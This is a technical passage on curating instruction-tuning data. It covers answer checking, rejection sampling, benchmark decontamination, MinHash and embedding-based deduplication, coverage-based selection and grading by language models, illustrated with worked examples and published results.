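For mathematics, a program can extract the final answer and compare it with a reference. It has to treat 1/2, 0.5 and 50% as equal, or it will reject correct answers because of their format. Since it ignores the working, it also accepts solutions in which two mistakes cancel out. This problem is worse with multiple-choice questions, because a model that guesses among four options will be right in about four attempts out of sixteen, and each of those four will have a correct letter and invented reasoning. Removing the options and asking for the answer itself avoids most of these lucky guesses.

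Running code against tests can reveal defective answers. For Olmo 3's Python data, Ettinger and colleagues generated up to sixteen answers per problem and kept those that passed tests written by GPT-4.1. But weak tests let faulty programs through, and a wrong test can reject every correct program. Benchmarks also contain errors. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found bugs in the solution or the tests of six out of 427 tasks in the cleaned version of MBPP, a set of beginners' Python exercises. When all sixteen answers to a problem fail, it is worth checking the test before deleting the problem.

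Programs can also verify some instructions, such as "use exactly three paragraphs", although counting paragraphs doesn't check their content. The equivalent check for tool use is to execute the calls. Xu and colleagues dropped candidate datasets whose conversations had been checked only by a judging model.

Without a reference answer or a test, a curator can sample the same model repeatedly and keep the most common answer. This works if the correct answer is more likely than any single wrong one, which fails when a problem invites a particular mistake. Suppose the question is: "A van drives to a town at 60 km/h and returns by the same road at 40 km/h. What is its average speed?" Sixteen invented samples might come out like this:

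| Answer | Samples | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 11 | (60 + 40) / 2 |
| 48 km/h | 4 | For 120 km each way, 240 km in 2 + 3 hours |
| 52 km/h | 1 | Arithmetic slip |

The correct answer is 48, because the van spends more time at the lower speed. But eleven of the sixteen answers are 50, so majority vote would select 50, and that answer would pass a 60 per cent agreement threshold.

When a model's most likely answer is wrong, drawing more samples makes the correct answer less likely to be the most common one. If the model answers 50 with probability 0.7 and the correct answer, 48, with probability 0.25, then 48 has about a 2 per cent chance of being the most common answer in sixteen samples and practically none in 64. Samples from a second model help only if that model does not make the same mistake. Checking for agreement is therefore a reasonable way to catch slips, which differ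 from sample to sample, but a poor way to catch misconceptions.

A judging model is the most flexible check and usually the hardest to trust. It can assess a letter or an explanation, which no exact rule can, but it may make the same errors as the teacher model, especially if the two come from the same family. Before relying on a judge, a curator should label a couple of hundred answers by hand and measure both the share of bad answers it accepts and the share of good answers it rejects. A single accuracy figure is not enough, because if 90 per cent of the answers are good, a judge that accepts everything is 90 per cent accurate but catches no bad answers.

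### Rejection sampling and DeepSeek-R1

These checks can also produce data. In rejection sampling, a model writes many answers to each prompt and a checker keeps those that pass. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, obtained most of the supervised data for its reasoning model this way.

DeepSeek's team sampled several responses to each reasoning prompt from a version of the model that had already been through reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, and kept only the correct ones. Rules could check the responses to many of these prompts. For others, the team had DeepSeek-V3, its general model, judge the response against a reference answer. The team also excluded reasoning that was hard to read because it mixed languages, ran on in long paragraphs or contained blocks of code, even when the answer was correct.

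About 600,000 reasoning examples remained. DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples on writing, factual questions, translation and the model's own identity, some of them reused from the supervised data for DeepSeek-V3. V3 wrote out reasoning before answering some of these prompts, but not for a simple greeting.

| Domain | Examples |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 |
| Code | 211,129 |
| Other science and engineering | 10,124 |
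| Logic | 10,395 |
| General | 177,812 |
| Total | 804,745 |

Three quarters of the examples are mathematics or code, which is roughly what one would expect from a method that needs checkable answers.

Rejection sampling also over-represents easy prompts. If the model attempts each problem sixteen times, one it solves 90 per cent of the time contributes about fourteen answers, while one it solves 5 per cent of the time contributes fewer than one on average, and 44 per cent of such problems contribute none. Keeping at most one or two answers per prompt removes most of the imbalance among the problems the model solves at least once. Getting answers to the unsolved problems takes more attempts or a stronger model.

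Xu and colleagues used the failures to decide which prompts needed a stronger model. A partly trained Apertus model made eight attempts at each checkable prompt. If at least one was correct, they kept the prompt in the mixture with a direct answer. If all eight failed, they paired the prompt with a verified reasoning trace from another model. The partly trained model solved 99 per cent of the instruction-following prompts at least once, but only 38.3 per cent of the mathematics prompts in DeepMath-103K and 11.9 per cent of those in OpenMathReasoning.

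### Deleting an example or repairing it

Deleting a bad answer also loses its prompt, which may have been the valuable part. *CoachLM* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2023) argues for repairing bad answers instead. The researchers trained a model on examples that human experts had revised, then had it revise the 52,000 examples in Alpaca. The share that ChatGPT graded as high quality rose from 17.7 to 78.9 per cent, and a model tuned on the revised data followed instructions 29.9 per cent better on average. Model graders often prefer longer answers, so length may explain some of the rise in grades. Still, filtering the original data at the same cut-off would have left fewer than 10,000 examples.

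Rewriting can turn a correct answer into a wrong one, so it helps to limit what a rewrite may change. Innovator-VL, an image dataset, had been stripped of the marks that separated the reasoning from the answer. Xu and colleagues had a model restore the structure and kept a result only if the ROUGE-L score (overlap in wording) between its answer and the original was above 0.9. About 2.7 million of the dataset's 24.8 million examples now have restored reasoning.

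The rule guards against wholesale rewriting but would miss a small, serious error. Changing "17" to "71" in a 30-word answer leaves 29 words in place, so the score is still about 0.97. The curator should compare any numbers in the answers separately.

Some answers have to be rewritten because their defects can't be cut out. Some answers in EuroBlocks were built around the identity of another developer's model, and replacing the developer's name would not have fixed them, so Xu and colleagues had them rewritten with the Apertus identity in the system message. They had a second model judge the rewritten answers in Nvidia's safety set.

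Repairing a defective answer is worth the effort when the prompt is hard to replace and somebody can check the result, as with a prompt in a rare language or a real user's unusual request. When the dataset already has thousands of similar prompts, such as school mathematics problems, deletion is fine. A repaired answer also comes from a new teacher model, which may have different terms of use and a different name for itself, so the answer has to go through the text rules again.

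### Matching word sequences against the tests

If a test question is in the training data, the model may recall its answer, and its score will overstate how well it handles new questions. Decontamination removes such examples. The usual method compares n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive tokens. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used runs of eight and removed a training example if it contained at least half of a test question's runs:

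$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{8-grams of the test question found in the training example}}{\text{all 8-grams of the test question}} \ge 0.5$$

A 40-token question has 33 runs of eight consecutive tokens, and changing one token in the middle breaks eight of them. Two changes far enough apart to break different runs leave 17 intact (52 per cent), and the rule still catches the copy. Three such changes leave only 9 (27 per cent), and the rule misses it. The method therefore finds lightly edited copies but misses almost any real paraphrase.

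Searching for matching runs of tokens also flags text that doesn't come from a test. Many questions share phrases such as "choose the correct answer from the following options", and mathematical notation breaks into single characters that recur often. Ettinger and colleagues looked through the matches and excluded irrelevant phrases for each test. In mathematics, they ignored runs of mostly one-character tokens.

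The software that they describe for decontaminating pretraining data handles common phrases more systematically, by weighting each n-gram by its rarity:

$$O = \frac{\sum_{x \in U_t \cap U_e} \text{idf}(x)}{\sum_{y \in U_e} \text{idf}(y)}$$

Here *U*ₑ is the set of n-grams in the test question, *U*ₜ is the set in the training passage, and idf is a weight that is high for rare n-grams. Suppose a question has two common n-grams with weight 1 and two rare ones with weight 8. A passage that shares only the common ones has a plain overlap of 50 per cent, but a weighted overlap of 2/18, or 11 per cent. If a test has both questions and answers, the software scores them separately, and the question normally counts for three quarters of the total and the answer for one quarter.

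### What Apertus 1.5 removed

Xu and colleagues compared their supervised text data with 595 benchmarks, also with a threshold of 0.5, and published the removals for 33 sources.

| Source | Before | Removed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroBlocks Multilingual | 346,751 | 60,367 | 17.41% |
| Instruction following | 201,481 | 13,455 | 6.68% |
| SciRIFF (scientific text) | 72,367 | 3,338 | 4.61% |
| OpenMathReasoning, with reasoning | 688,801 | 22,412 | 3.25% |
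| OpenCodeReasoning v2 | 529,210 | 16,782 | 3.17% |
| OpenMathReasoning | 2,362,555 | 55,490 | 2.35% |
| Medical-o1 | 13,696 | 311 | 2.27% |
| OpenAssistant | 7,125 | 97 | 1.36% |
| Llama-Nemotron Chat | 20,853 | 264 | 1.27% |
| NuminaMath 1.5 | 417,101 | 4,908 | 1.18% |
| SmolTalk2 (magpie) | 264,257 | 2,019 | 0.76% |
| Llama-Nemotron Safety | 13,797 | 31 | 0.22% |
| 21 other sources | 1,175,464 | 64 | 0.01% |
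| Total | 6,113,458 | 179,538 | 2.94% |

A high removal rate is weak evidence that a source was contaminated. EuroBlocks accounts for a third of all removals, but nearly all of its removed examples were unrelated to any test. Xu and colleagues attribute its high rate mainly to false positives, which are common in multilingual data. Most of the matches in the instruction-following set also seem harmless, because they share a format with IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, but don't necessarily copy its questions.

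Flags in multilingual data can also be correct. The search flagged 9,114 examples in another set, PangeaInstruct. Xu and colleagues read 100 of them and judged about 71 per cent to be real translations of benchmark questions, with a margin of error of about nine points. The same kind of search was almost entirely wrong about the other multilingual set, and reading the matches was the only way to tell the two cases apart.

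They kept the threshold at 0.5 and accepted the false positives because missing a test question seemed worse than losing a training example. This is usually sensible when data is plentiful. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus v1 Technical Report*, had also found that removing test questions from Tülu 3's data barely changed the scores. But 60,367 conversations in languages other than English are harder to replace than the same number of mathematics problems. A curator should count removals by language before accepting them. If most are in two or three languages, a higher threshold for those languages may be worth the extra reading.

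One can choose a threshold by running the search at several settings, such as 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and reading about 100 matches from each band between them. The threshold can go up if most matches between 0.5 and 0.7 are false positives, and it should come down if matches between 0.3 and 0.5 include real test questions.

The list of sources also needs checking. The Apertus report describes all datasets in the text mixture as decontaminated, but its table of removals omits seven of them. One is MedMCQA, whose medical questions other developers use as a benchmark. This could be just a gap in the table, since a benchmark's training questions are normally separate from its test questions, but readers can't confirm this without a count.

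Text matching did not work for image data, where thousands of examples share the same templated question. Xu and colleagues instead compared the images' perceptual hashes, short codes computed from how a picture looks, with those of about 950,000 benchmark images. The method found near-copies of ordinary photographs, but it also wrongly matched different satellite images and different medical scans, which tend to look alike. The team had to set the matching thresholds for those images by hand.

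### Copies that decontamination missed

Even exact copies of test questions can survive decontamination. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5 per cent of the puzzles in ZebraLogic, a logic-grid test, in the reinforcement-learning set for Olmo 3's Instruct model. Ettinger and colleagues, who report ZebraLogic scores, had applied their decontamination procedure to all stages of post-training. They have since fixed the error.

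The model scored 18 per cent on ZebraLogic after supervised training, 28.4 after preference training and 32.9 after reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues found no copies in the preference data, so they attribute the gain from preference training to better reasoning. They think the copies probably caused the gain from reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning can improve reasoning too, and there is no run without the copies for comparison. The safest precaution is to search the final files of every training stage, after all mixing and repair, for questions from each benchmark whose score will be published.

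### Matching by meaning

Spiesberger and colleagues focus mainly on what they call semantic duplicates, training examples that teach the solution to a test question in different words. They computed embeddings for all the Instruct model's post-training data and a 1 per cent sample of the pretraining data. For each question in MBPP and in a set of programming-contest problems from CodeForces, they took candidates from the 0.1 per cent of training texts with the most similar embeddings. They then used a model to judge whether each candidate was a duplicate.

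Every MBPP question and 75.9 per cent of the CodeForces problems had at least one duplicate. Olmo 3's decontamination method would have removed 5.83 per cent of the duplicate pairs for CodeForces and 0.10 per cent for MBPP. Adding other developers' methods and standard baselines would have raised these figures only to 10.87 per cent for CodeForces (five methods combined) and 0.57 per cent for MBPP (seven methods combined).

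Embedding similarity alone isn't accurate enough to decide what to remove. Between 60 and 85 per cent of the candidates with a cosine similarity above 0.8 were real duplicates, and the share fell almost to zero at the lowest similarities. Removing everything above 0.8 would therefore delete a good deal of harmless material and leave the duplicates below that level. Spiesberger and colleagues used embeddings only to shortlist candidates, and compared the judge's labels with their own on 190 pairs. The judge identified at least 96 per cent of the pairs they considered identical or equivalent, and wrongly flagged at most 5.5 per cent of the non-duplicates. However, it missed 30.4 per cent of the CodeForces pairs in which the training problem was a more general version of the test problem.

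They also trained a smaller model to replace the judge in detecting duplicates on MBPP. Of the pairs it flagged, 97.7 per cent were duplicates, but a quarter of all pairs in that trial were duplicates. It found 89.3 per cent of the duplicates and wrongly flagged 0.7 per cent of the other pairs. If only one pair in a hundred were a duplicate, the same error rates would make 44 per cent of its flags wrong. A classifier like this is useful on a shortlist, where duplicates are common, but on a whole pool it would remove too many items that are not duplicates.

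### Whether semantic duplicates should go

To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split three tests in half, trained Olmo 3 Instruct on duplicates of one half and tested it on both halves. They used only the murder mysteries from MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories. The table shows accuracy on the half whose questions were not duplicated.

| Training data | MuSR | ZebraLogic | MBPP |
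|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 36.9% | 46.4% |
| Exact copies of the other half | 87.3% | 43.4% | 48.8% |
| Semantic duplicates of the other half | 86.0–87.9% | 28.4–36.8% | 53.6% |
| Similar texts that are not duplicates | 65.3–68.6% | 22.9% | 48.8% |

On MuSR, the model improved by about 20 points on mysteries it had never seen in any form, so it had not simply memorised answers. Its score on another detective test did not change, but that score was close to chance, so this is poor evidence that the skill failed to transfer. Part of the improvement may come from the stronger model that wrote the reasoning in the training examples, since better teacher models increased the gain.

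In a more realistic trial, they replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with MuSR duplicates, four for each of 125 questions. In all three models they tested, accuracy on the other 125 questions was 10 to 11 points higher than after clean training. However, they based the number of duplicates on the rate for MBPP, and had found no natural duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's post-training data. The figures also come from ten passes over the data, whereas Ettinger and colleagues trained for two. After five passes, Olmo 3 showed no advantage on those questions. The trial shows that duplicates can inflate a score, but it gives a poor estimate of how much they inflated any published score.

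Deleting every semantic duplicate would be a mistake in some subjects. One of the MBPP duplicates is a function that flattens a nested list, which any decent collection of Python exercises will include. Removing everything of this kind would remove much of beginners' Python. Training on MBPP duplicates raised the score on HumanEval, a separate programming test, from 55.3 to 67.0 per cent, which looks more like learning to program than like contamination.

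It seems reasonable to remove exact copies, translations and close rewordings of test questions, but to keep ordinary exercises even when a test includes the same task. The score on such a test partly measures what the dataset taught directly. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend also reporting a second test from the same field, one on which the model already scores well above chance. If only the first score rises, the model has probably learned little beyond that test's kind of question.

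## Removing duplicates while keeping coverage

Even after filtering for defects and test questions, a pool can contain the same request hundreds of times. Each copy adds to the training loss, so a request that appears 200 times has 200 times the weight of one that appears once. Most methods for finding copies measure how similar two texts look, so removing the matches can also remove examples that look alike but teach different things.

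Exact duplicates are identical apart from capitalization and spacing. Near-duplicates share most of their wording, and semantic duplicates make the same request in different words. *SemDeDup* (Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues, 2023) also describes redundant data that is not duplicated, such as photographs of two golden retrievers in two parks. In instruction data, an equivalent would be two word problems about different shops that need the same subtraction. Removing true duplicates loses little, but thinning out redundant examples reduces practice at a task, so it requires deciding how much practice the model should get at each one.

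### What to compare

Comparing only the prompts or only the answers can be misleading.

| Prompts | Answers | Likely explanation | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | A copy | Keep one |
| Same | Different | Several solutions, or answers that contradict each other | Read a sample before removing any |
| Different | Same | Labels such as "yes", or a stock refusal | Keep them, but count how often the answer occurs |

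The safest way to remove exact duplicates is to compare the prompt and answer together. *CuratorKIT* (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source library that does this for instruction-tuning data, so it removes a repeated prompt only if the answer is repeated too. Comparing only prompts would delete most of OpenThoughts3, which deliberately has several answers per prompt, while comparing only answers would delete nearly all yes-or-no questions.

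For near-duplicates, it makes sense to compare prompts first, then check the answers before deleting anything. The prompt should include all earlier turns of a conversation, since "make it shorter" is a different request after a poem than after a contract. It should usually leave out the system message, which can make unrelated requests look similar. If two examples share a system message with 50 distinct word sequences and each has ten more of its own, they have 50 of 70 sequences in common, or 71 per cent, even if the users asked for different things.

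### ROUGE-L and word order

Self-Instruct rejects a new instruction if its ROUGE-L similarity to any instruction in the pool is 0.7 or more. Lin, in *ROUGE*, introduced this measure to compare machine-written summaries with human ones. It finds the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For texts of *m* and *n* words,

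$$R = \frac{\text{LCS}}{m}, \qquad P = \frac{\text{LCS}}{n}, \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

R is the share of one text that the common series covers, P is the share of the other, and F combines the two with equal weight. When the texts have the same length, R, P and F are equal.

Here are two requests compared with "Write a short poem about the sea", which has seven words.

| Request | Words in common, in order | ROUGE-L | Result at 0.7 |
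|---|---|---|---|
| Write a short story about the sea | write, a, short, about, the, sea | 6/7 = 0.86 | Rejected |
| Compose a brief poem on the ocean | a, poem, the | 3/7 = 0.43 | Accepted |

Both results are wrong if the aim is to collect different tasks. Writing a story and writing a poem are different tasks, while the other two requests ask for the same thing in different words. Changing the threshold can't fix both results, because the pair with different tasks scores higher than the pair with the same task.

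ROUGE-L accounts for word order, which helps distinguish some instructions that use the same words. "Translate the French sentence into English" and "Translate the English sentence into French" contain the same six words, but only four match in order. The score is 0.67, low enough for Self-Instruct to keep both.

A strict threshold also costs money when every rejected instruction came from a paid model. Kim and colleagues raised it from 0.7 to 0.85 in SEDI-INSTRUCT, their variant of Self-Instruct. The share of generated instructions that the filter rejected fell from about half to about 20 per cent, and collecting 10,000 instructions took 36 per cent fewer calls to the model. (The poem and the story would still collide, at 0.86.)

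SEDI-INSTRUCT makes up for the extra repetition in its instructions by sorting them into 16 clusters and building each training batch of 16 from one instruction per cluster. It also replaces weak seed tasks during training. Llama 3 8B averaged 46.9 on four benchmarks when trained on 30,164 instructions from SEDI-INSTRUCT, and 46.1 when trained on the same number from Self-Instruct.

The paper reports a 5.2 per cent gain in accuracy, which matches the average of the four relative gains. Most of that gain comes from one chat benchmark, where the win rate rose from 4.6 to 5.4 per cent. Kim and colleagues did not test the looser threshold alone, so the small improvement could come from the batches or the new seeds. Their results suggest that a threshold of 0.7 rejects many instructions that would do no harm, at least when the batches are varied.

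### MinHash

Self-Instruct compares each new instruction with every one it has kept. This is practical for 50,000 instructions, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the pool. Leskovec (2025) calculates that a million documents have about 500 billion pairs, which would take five days to compare at a million comparisons a second. Ten million documents would take more than a year. MinHash avoids most of these comparisons by finding the pairs that are likely to be similar.

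It starts by cutting each text into shingles, which are n-grams of words or characters. The Jaccard similarity *s* of two texts is the number of shingles they share divided by the number of distinct shingles across both. With two-word shingles, the requests for a sea poem and a sea story share four ("write a", "a short", "about the" and "the sea") out of eight, so *s* is 0.5. The requests for a sea poem and an ocean poem share none.

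The program then puts all possible shingles in a random order and records which of a text's shingles comes first. For the poem and the story, each of the eight shingles is equally likely to come first. The two records match if that first shingle is one of the four the texts share, so the chance of a match is 4/8, which equals *s*. Repeating this with 100 random orders gives each text a signature of 100 values, regardless of its length. In practice, hash functions (which turn text into scrambled numbers) replace the random orders.

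Comparing every pair of signatures would still take too long, so the program divides each signature into *b* bands of *r* values. It examines a pair only if all the values agree in at least one band. The chance that one band agrees is *s*ʳ, so the chance of detecting the pair is

$$1 - (1 - s^r)^b$$

When MinHash signatures are split into 20 bands of 5 values, two texts with Jaccard similarity *s* have at least one identical band with probability 1 − (1 − *s*⁵)²⁰. This probability is 0.47 at *s* = 0.5 and above 0.999 at *s* = 0.8. The program groups texts that have an identical band, so it can find the pairs without comparing all the signatures.

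The number and length of the bands determine how sharply the method separates similar pairs from dissimilar ones. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* uses 14 bands of 8 hashes on multilingual pretraining data. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) uses 450 bands of 20.

| Bands | Values per text | *s* = 0.5 | *s* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 5 | 100 | 47% | 99.96% |
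| 14 of 8 | 112 | 5% | 92% |
| 450 of 20 | 9,000 | 0.04% | 99.5% |

Long bands reduce false alarms, and using many bands keeps the method from missing real matches, but the signatures then take up 90 times as much space.

A pair that matches in one band still has to be checked, and the result can depend on which check is used. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) requires an estimated Jaccard similarity above 0.8, so the poem and story requests are not duplicates. Lee and colleagues require an edit similarity above 0.8, calculated as 1 − (number of changes needed to turn one text into the other / length of the longer text). Changing one word in seven gives 0.86, so under this check the same two requests are duplicates.

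Most of these settings come from pretraining, where documents are long. With five-word shingles, a seven-word prompt has only three shingles, and changing the middle word changes all three. *Finding Similar Items*, a textbook chapter on these methods, recommends shingles of five characters for emails and nine for research articles. Short prompts probably need the shorter length. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use three-character shingles and a threshold of 0.85 by default.

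*A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) reports that MinHash is more likely to mistake long documents for duplicates because it ignores the order of the shingles. One project therefore stopped deleting near-duplicates longer than 6,000 characters and removed only the repeated passages. In instruction data, long conversations and pasted documents deserve the same caution.

Grouping the matches can also delete too much. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* puts two texts in the same group if a chain of matches connects them, and keeps one text from each group. If A resembles B and B resembles C, A and C end up in the same group even when they have little in common. Prompts written from a template can form long chains, so it is worth reading the largest groups before deleting anything.

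Deduplication has clear benefits in pretraining. Lee and colleagues found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in C4, a large collection of web text, and models trained on deduplicated data repeated memorised text a tenth as often. Many of the near-duplicates they found were machine-generated pages that differed only in names, places or dates, but in instruction data a different name or date may change the answer.

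### Duplicates in different words

Finding reworded duplicates, such as "Compose a brief poem on the ocean" for a prompt already in the dataset, requires comparing meaning. SemDeDup computes an embedding for every example and groups the embeddings into *k* clusters with k-means, which repeatedly assigns each example to the nearest cluster centre and then recomputes the centres. It then compares pairs by cosine similarity only within each cluster, treats pairs above a threshold as duplicates, and keeps one example from each group of duplicates.

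If the clusters are equal in size, this divides the number of comparisons by *k*. A million examples form about 500 billion pairs, but splitting them into 1,000 equal clusters leaves about 500 million to compare. Abbas and colleagues reduced the comparisons for 440 million images from about 1.9 × 10¹⁷ to 4.6 × 10¹². The embeddings still have to be computed, and NVIDIA's version of the method requires a graphics processor, according to its documentation. Clustering also misses duplicates that fall on either side of a boundary. *Fine-T2I* (2026), on prompts for image generators, describes a second pass that searches for duplicates across groups.

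Abbas and colleagues removed 37 per cent of their images without lowering accuracy on ImageNet, a test of image recognition. Removing half lowered accuracy by less than half a point, while removing images at random did much more damage. On C4, the efficiency gain was smaller, at 15 per cent. These results are not direct evidence about instruction tuning. The image collection included about 318,000 copies of an "Image not found" icon, whereas an already filtered set of prompts may contain few duplicates.

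SemDeDup compared images without using their captions. Applied the same way to instruction data, it would compare prompts without using the answers. It also kept the image furthest from the centre of the cluster. For instruction data, keeping the example with the best answer would be more sensible.

Similarity thresholds from different projects are not comparable, because every embedding model has its own scale. *Fine-T2I* uses 0.8 and *CuratorKIT* uses 0.92. Abbas and colleagues removed 37 per cent of their images at 0.93, 50 per cent at about 0.88 and 80 per cent at 0.74. As with decontamination, the way to choose a threshold is to read pairs from each similarity range.

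*Fine-T2I* uses embeddings instead of MinHash because generated prompts often share a template but differ in an important detail, and MinHash can wrongly match them as duplicates. Embeddings can also wrongly match prompts that are close in meaning, such as "Convert 5 miles to kilometres" and "Convert 8 miles to kilometres", or "Give me reasons to rent" and "Give me reasons not to rent". Comparing numbers and negations separately before removing such pairs helps prevent this.

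Exact matching should come first, then MinHash, then embeddings, because each step takes more compute than the one before. *ManufactuBERT* (2025) used MinHash followed by SemDeDup on web pages about manufacturing and removed about 80 per cent of them. Removing that much of an instruction pool would be a reason to check the thresholds before training.

### Choosing examples for coverage

Removing duplicates does not balance a pool. Suppose 10,000 distinct examples include 9,000 writing tasks, 900 coding tasks, 90 translations and 10 unit conversions. A random tenth would have about 900 writing tasks and one unit conversion. Coverage methods are designed to keep the rare tasks when the pool has to shrink.

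The simplest method is clustering with quotas. For a dataset of 1,000 examples split among writing, coding, translation and conversion tasks, a quota of 250 per group keeps all 90 translations and all 10 conversions. The 400 unused places can go to writing and coding, which gives each 450 examples. In practice, k-means clusters the embeddings and may group examples by topic when the curator wants to group them by skill, so a poem about Python can end up with a Python program. With too few clusters, rare tasks also get merged into large groups.

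K-centre selection, which needs no quotas, chooses a fixed number of examples so that no example in the pool is far from a chosen one. Finding the best set is slow for a large pool, so programs usually start with one example and keep adding whichever is furthest from everything chosen so far.

Take five examples with invented two-dimensional embeddings, from which the method has to choose three, starting with A.

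| Example | Position | Distance to A | Distance to nearest chosen, after adding E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Poem about the sea | (0, 0) | – | – |
| B. Story about the sea | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| C. Poem about autumn | (0, 2) | 2 | 2 |
| D. Sort a list in Python | (6, 0) | 6 | 6 |
| E. Garbled text | (0, 8) | 8 | – |

E is furthest from A, so the method adds it. D is 6 from A and 10 from E, so its nearest chosen example is 6 away. B and C are both closer to a chosen example, so the method adds D next. Every remaining example is then within 2 of A, D or E. This selection covers the space well, but it includes the garbled text and leaves out two good examples. Defective examples are often unlike everything else, so k-centre selection should come after the checks for defects.

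A determinantal point process weighs variety against quality. It assigns a probability to every possible subset, with higher probabilities for subsets whose members differ. One common way to measure the similarity of two examples at distance *d* is

$$K_{ij} = e^{-\gamma d^2}$$

where γ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. The probability of a subset is proportional to the determinant of its table of similarities, which for two examples is 1 − *K*². With γ = 0.1, A and B score 0.18, A and C score 0.55, and A and D score 0.999. The method strongly prefers pairing the poem with the Python task over pairing it with the story. A and E score almost exactly 1, so going further away brings practically no extra reward once two examples are clearly different.

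Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity Measurement and Subset Selection for Instruction Tuning Datasets*, add a quality score *q* for each example and maximise

$$\lambda \sum_{i \in Y} \log q_i + (1-\lambda) \log \det(K_Y)$$

over subsets *Y* of the desired size. The first term rewards quality, the second rewards variety, and λ sets the balance. If E has a low quality score, the method will choose D instead. An exact search is impractical, so a program adds one example at a time, each time taking the one that raises the total most. This is feasible for pools of several hundred thousand examples.

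To test the method, they trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 10,000 examples selected from 50,000 in either Alpaca or UltraChat, a set of longer generated conversations. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model. None of these selections used quality scores.

| Selection | Alpaca | UltraChat |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 examples | 21% | 64% |
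| Random | 18% | 57% |
| Deduplication by embeddings | 19% | 58% |
| Determinantal, same embeddings | 20% | 58% |
| Determinantal, gradients | 26% | 58% |

The only clear gain came on Alpaca, when the method compared gradients, which describe how training on each example would change the model. Even that gain is open to doubt, because the model's answers were longer (104 tokens on average, against 90 with random selection) and the GPT-4 judge favours longer answers. The average score on five other benchmarks was about the same (21.7 against 21.6). On UltraChat, which is more varied, the choice of method hardly mattered. Wang, Shen and colleagues conclude that random selection after basic deduplication may be adequate for diverse datasets.

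Topic tags are easier to inspect than embeddings because a curator can read the list of tags and see what is missing. In #InsTag, a language model labels each prompt with its topics and the user's intentions, such as "poetry" or "sorting a list". A selection procedure then goes through the pool and keeps each example that adds a new tag to the selection. But a model may use "SQL", "databases" and "database query" for the same thing, so the tags need merging. One example per tag is also too few for most skills, so it is better to set a higher minimum for each tag.

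### When repetition should stay

For some rare skills, almost all the examples are near-duplicates. Questions about the model's identity, such as "Who made you?" and "Which company built you?", differ very little, so aggressive deduplication could leave too few to outweigh what the base model learned about other assistants. Safety data also has pairs that are valuable because they look alike but need opposite responses, such as "How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I kill a python?", where the second may be about someone's pet.

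Different wordings of one task are useful too, because users will phrase it differently. Wang, Shen and colleagues note that the early academic collections used several templates per task for this reason. The two poem requests could therefore both stay, preferably with different poems as answers, but fifty paraphrases with the same answer are much harder to justify.

Several solutions to one problem can use different methods. The gains that RRV and colleagues saw after reinforcement learning came from training on solutions with different strategies. But sixteen samples from one model may all use the same method, so a curator should compare the solutions and keep those that use different methods.

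These exceptions are based more on reasoning than on measurement, since none of the deduplication studies trained otherwise identical models with and without such repetitions. If a skill needs more weight, it is still better to remove accidental copies first and then repeat chosen examples, because the number of repetitions is recorded and can be changed later.

### Checking that no category has vanished

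As with the filters for Olmo 3, an overall removal rate may not show which categories lost the most examples. Counting each category before and after deduplication, as in this invented pool, takes minutes.

| Category | Before | After | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 6,000 | 4,200 | 70% |
| Code | 3,000 | 2,400 | 80% |
| Unit conversion | 400 | 12 | 3% |
| Model's identity | 290 | 9 | 3% |
| Total | 9,690 | 6,621 | 68% |

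Two categories have almost disappeared, although the overall rate of 68 per cent looks reasonable. The categories should come from source labels, tags or keyword searches, because clusters built from the embeddings used to find duplicates would repeat any errors that caused the removals. Similar counts by language, number of turns and answer length are also worthwhile.

A fixed rule helps catch lost coverage, for example by flagging any category whose retention rate is less than half the overall rate or that falls below 100 examples. Someone should then compare 50 removed examples from that category with the examples that caused their removal. If most are true duplicates, the category never had much variety and needs new prompts. If most are different tasks, the curator can restore them and raise the similarity threshold for that category.

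Restoring examples is easy only if the program has kept them. *CuratorKIT* writes every rejected example to a file with the reason for its removal, and warns when a category falls short of its target share. It also rebalances the categories before applying any limit on the total size, so that the limit doesn't trim a pool whose proportions are still wrong.

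## Scoring examples for quality, difficulty and usefulness

After exclusions and deduplication, a pool is often still larger than the training budget, so the curator has to score and rank the remaining examples. The score can be a language model's rating of the answer, a measure of how well a model already predicts the answer, the example's similarity to a target task, or just a token count. These scores measure different properties, and two of them can rank the same examples in opposite orders.

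### A language model as the grader

The most direct method is to ask a strong model to rate each example. *AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to rate the accuracy of the responses in all 52,002 Alpaca examples from 0 to 5. It kept the 9,229 examples that scored at least 4.5 and trained LLaMA on them with Alpaca's original settings.

GPT-4 rated the resulting model above Alpaca on all four test sets. In a small human study of 160 prompts, the majority vote of three people favoured the 13-billion-parameter AlpaGasus 63 times and Alpaca 33 times, with 64 ties. But on MMLU, which tests knowledge, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 38.8, compared with 40.9 when trained on all the data.

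The marks were very coarse. When Chen and colleagues lowered the cut-off to 4.0, the selection grew to about 39,000 examples. ChatGPT gave marks in half-point steps, so roughly 30,000 examples, more than half the dataset, must have scored exactly 4.0. No cut-off would select about 20,000 examples, so a curator who wanted that many would need a second score to break the ties. The prompt also has ChatGPT give the mark before the explanation. A model writes from left to right, so the explanation comes too late to affect the mark. Asking for the explanation first is an easy change and may give better marks.

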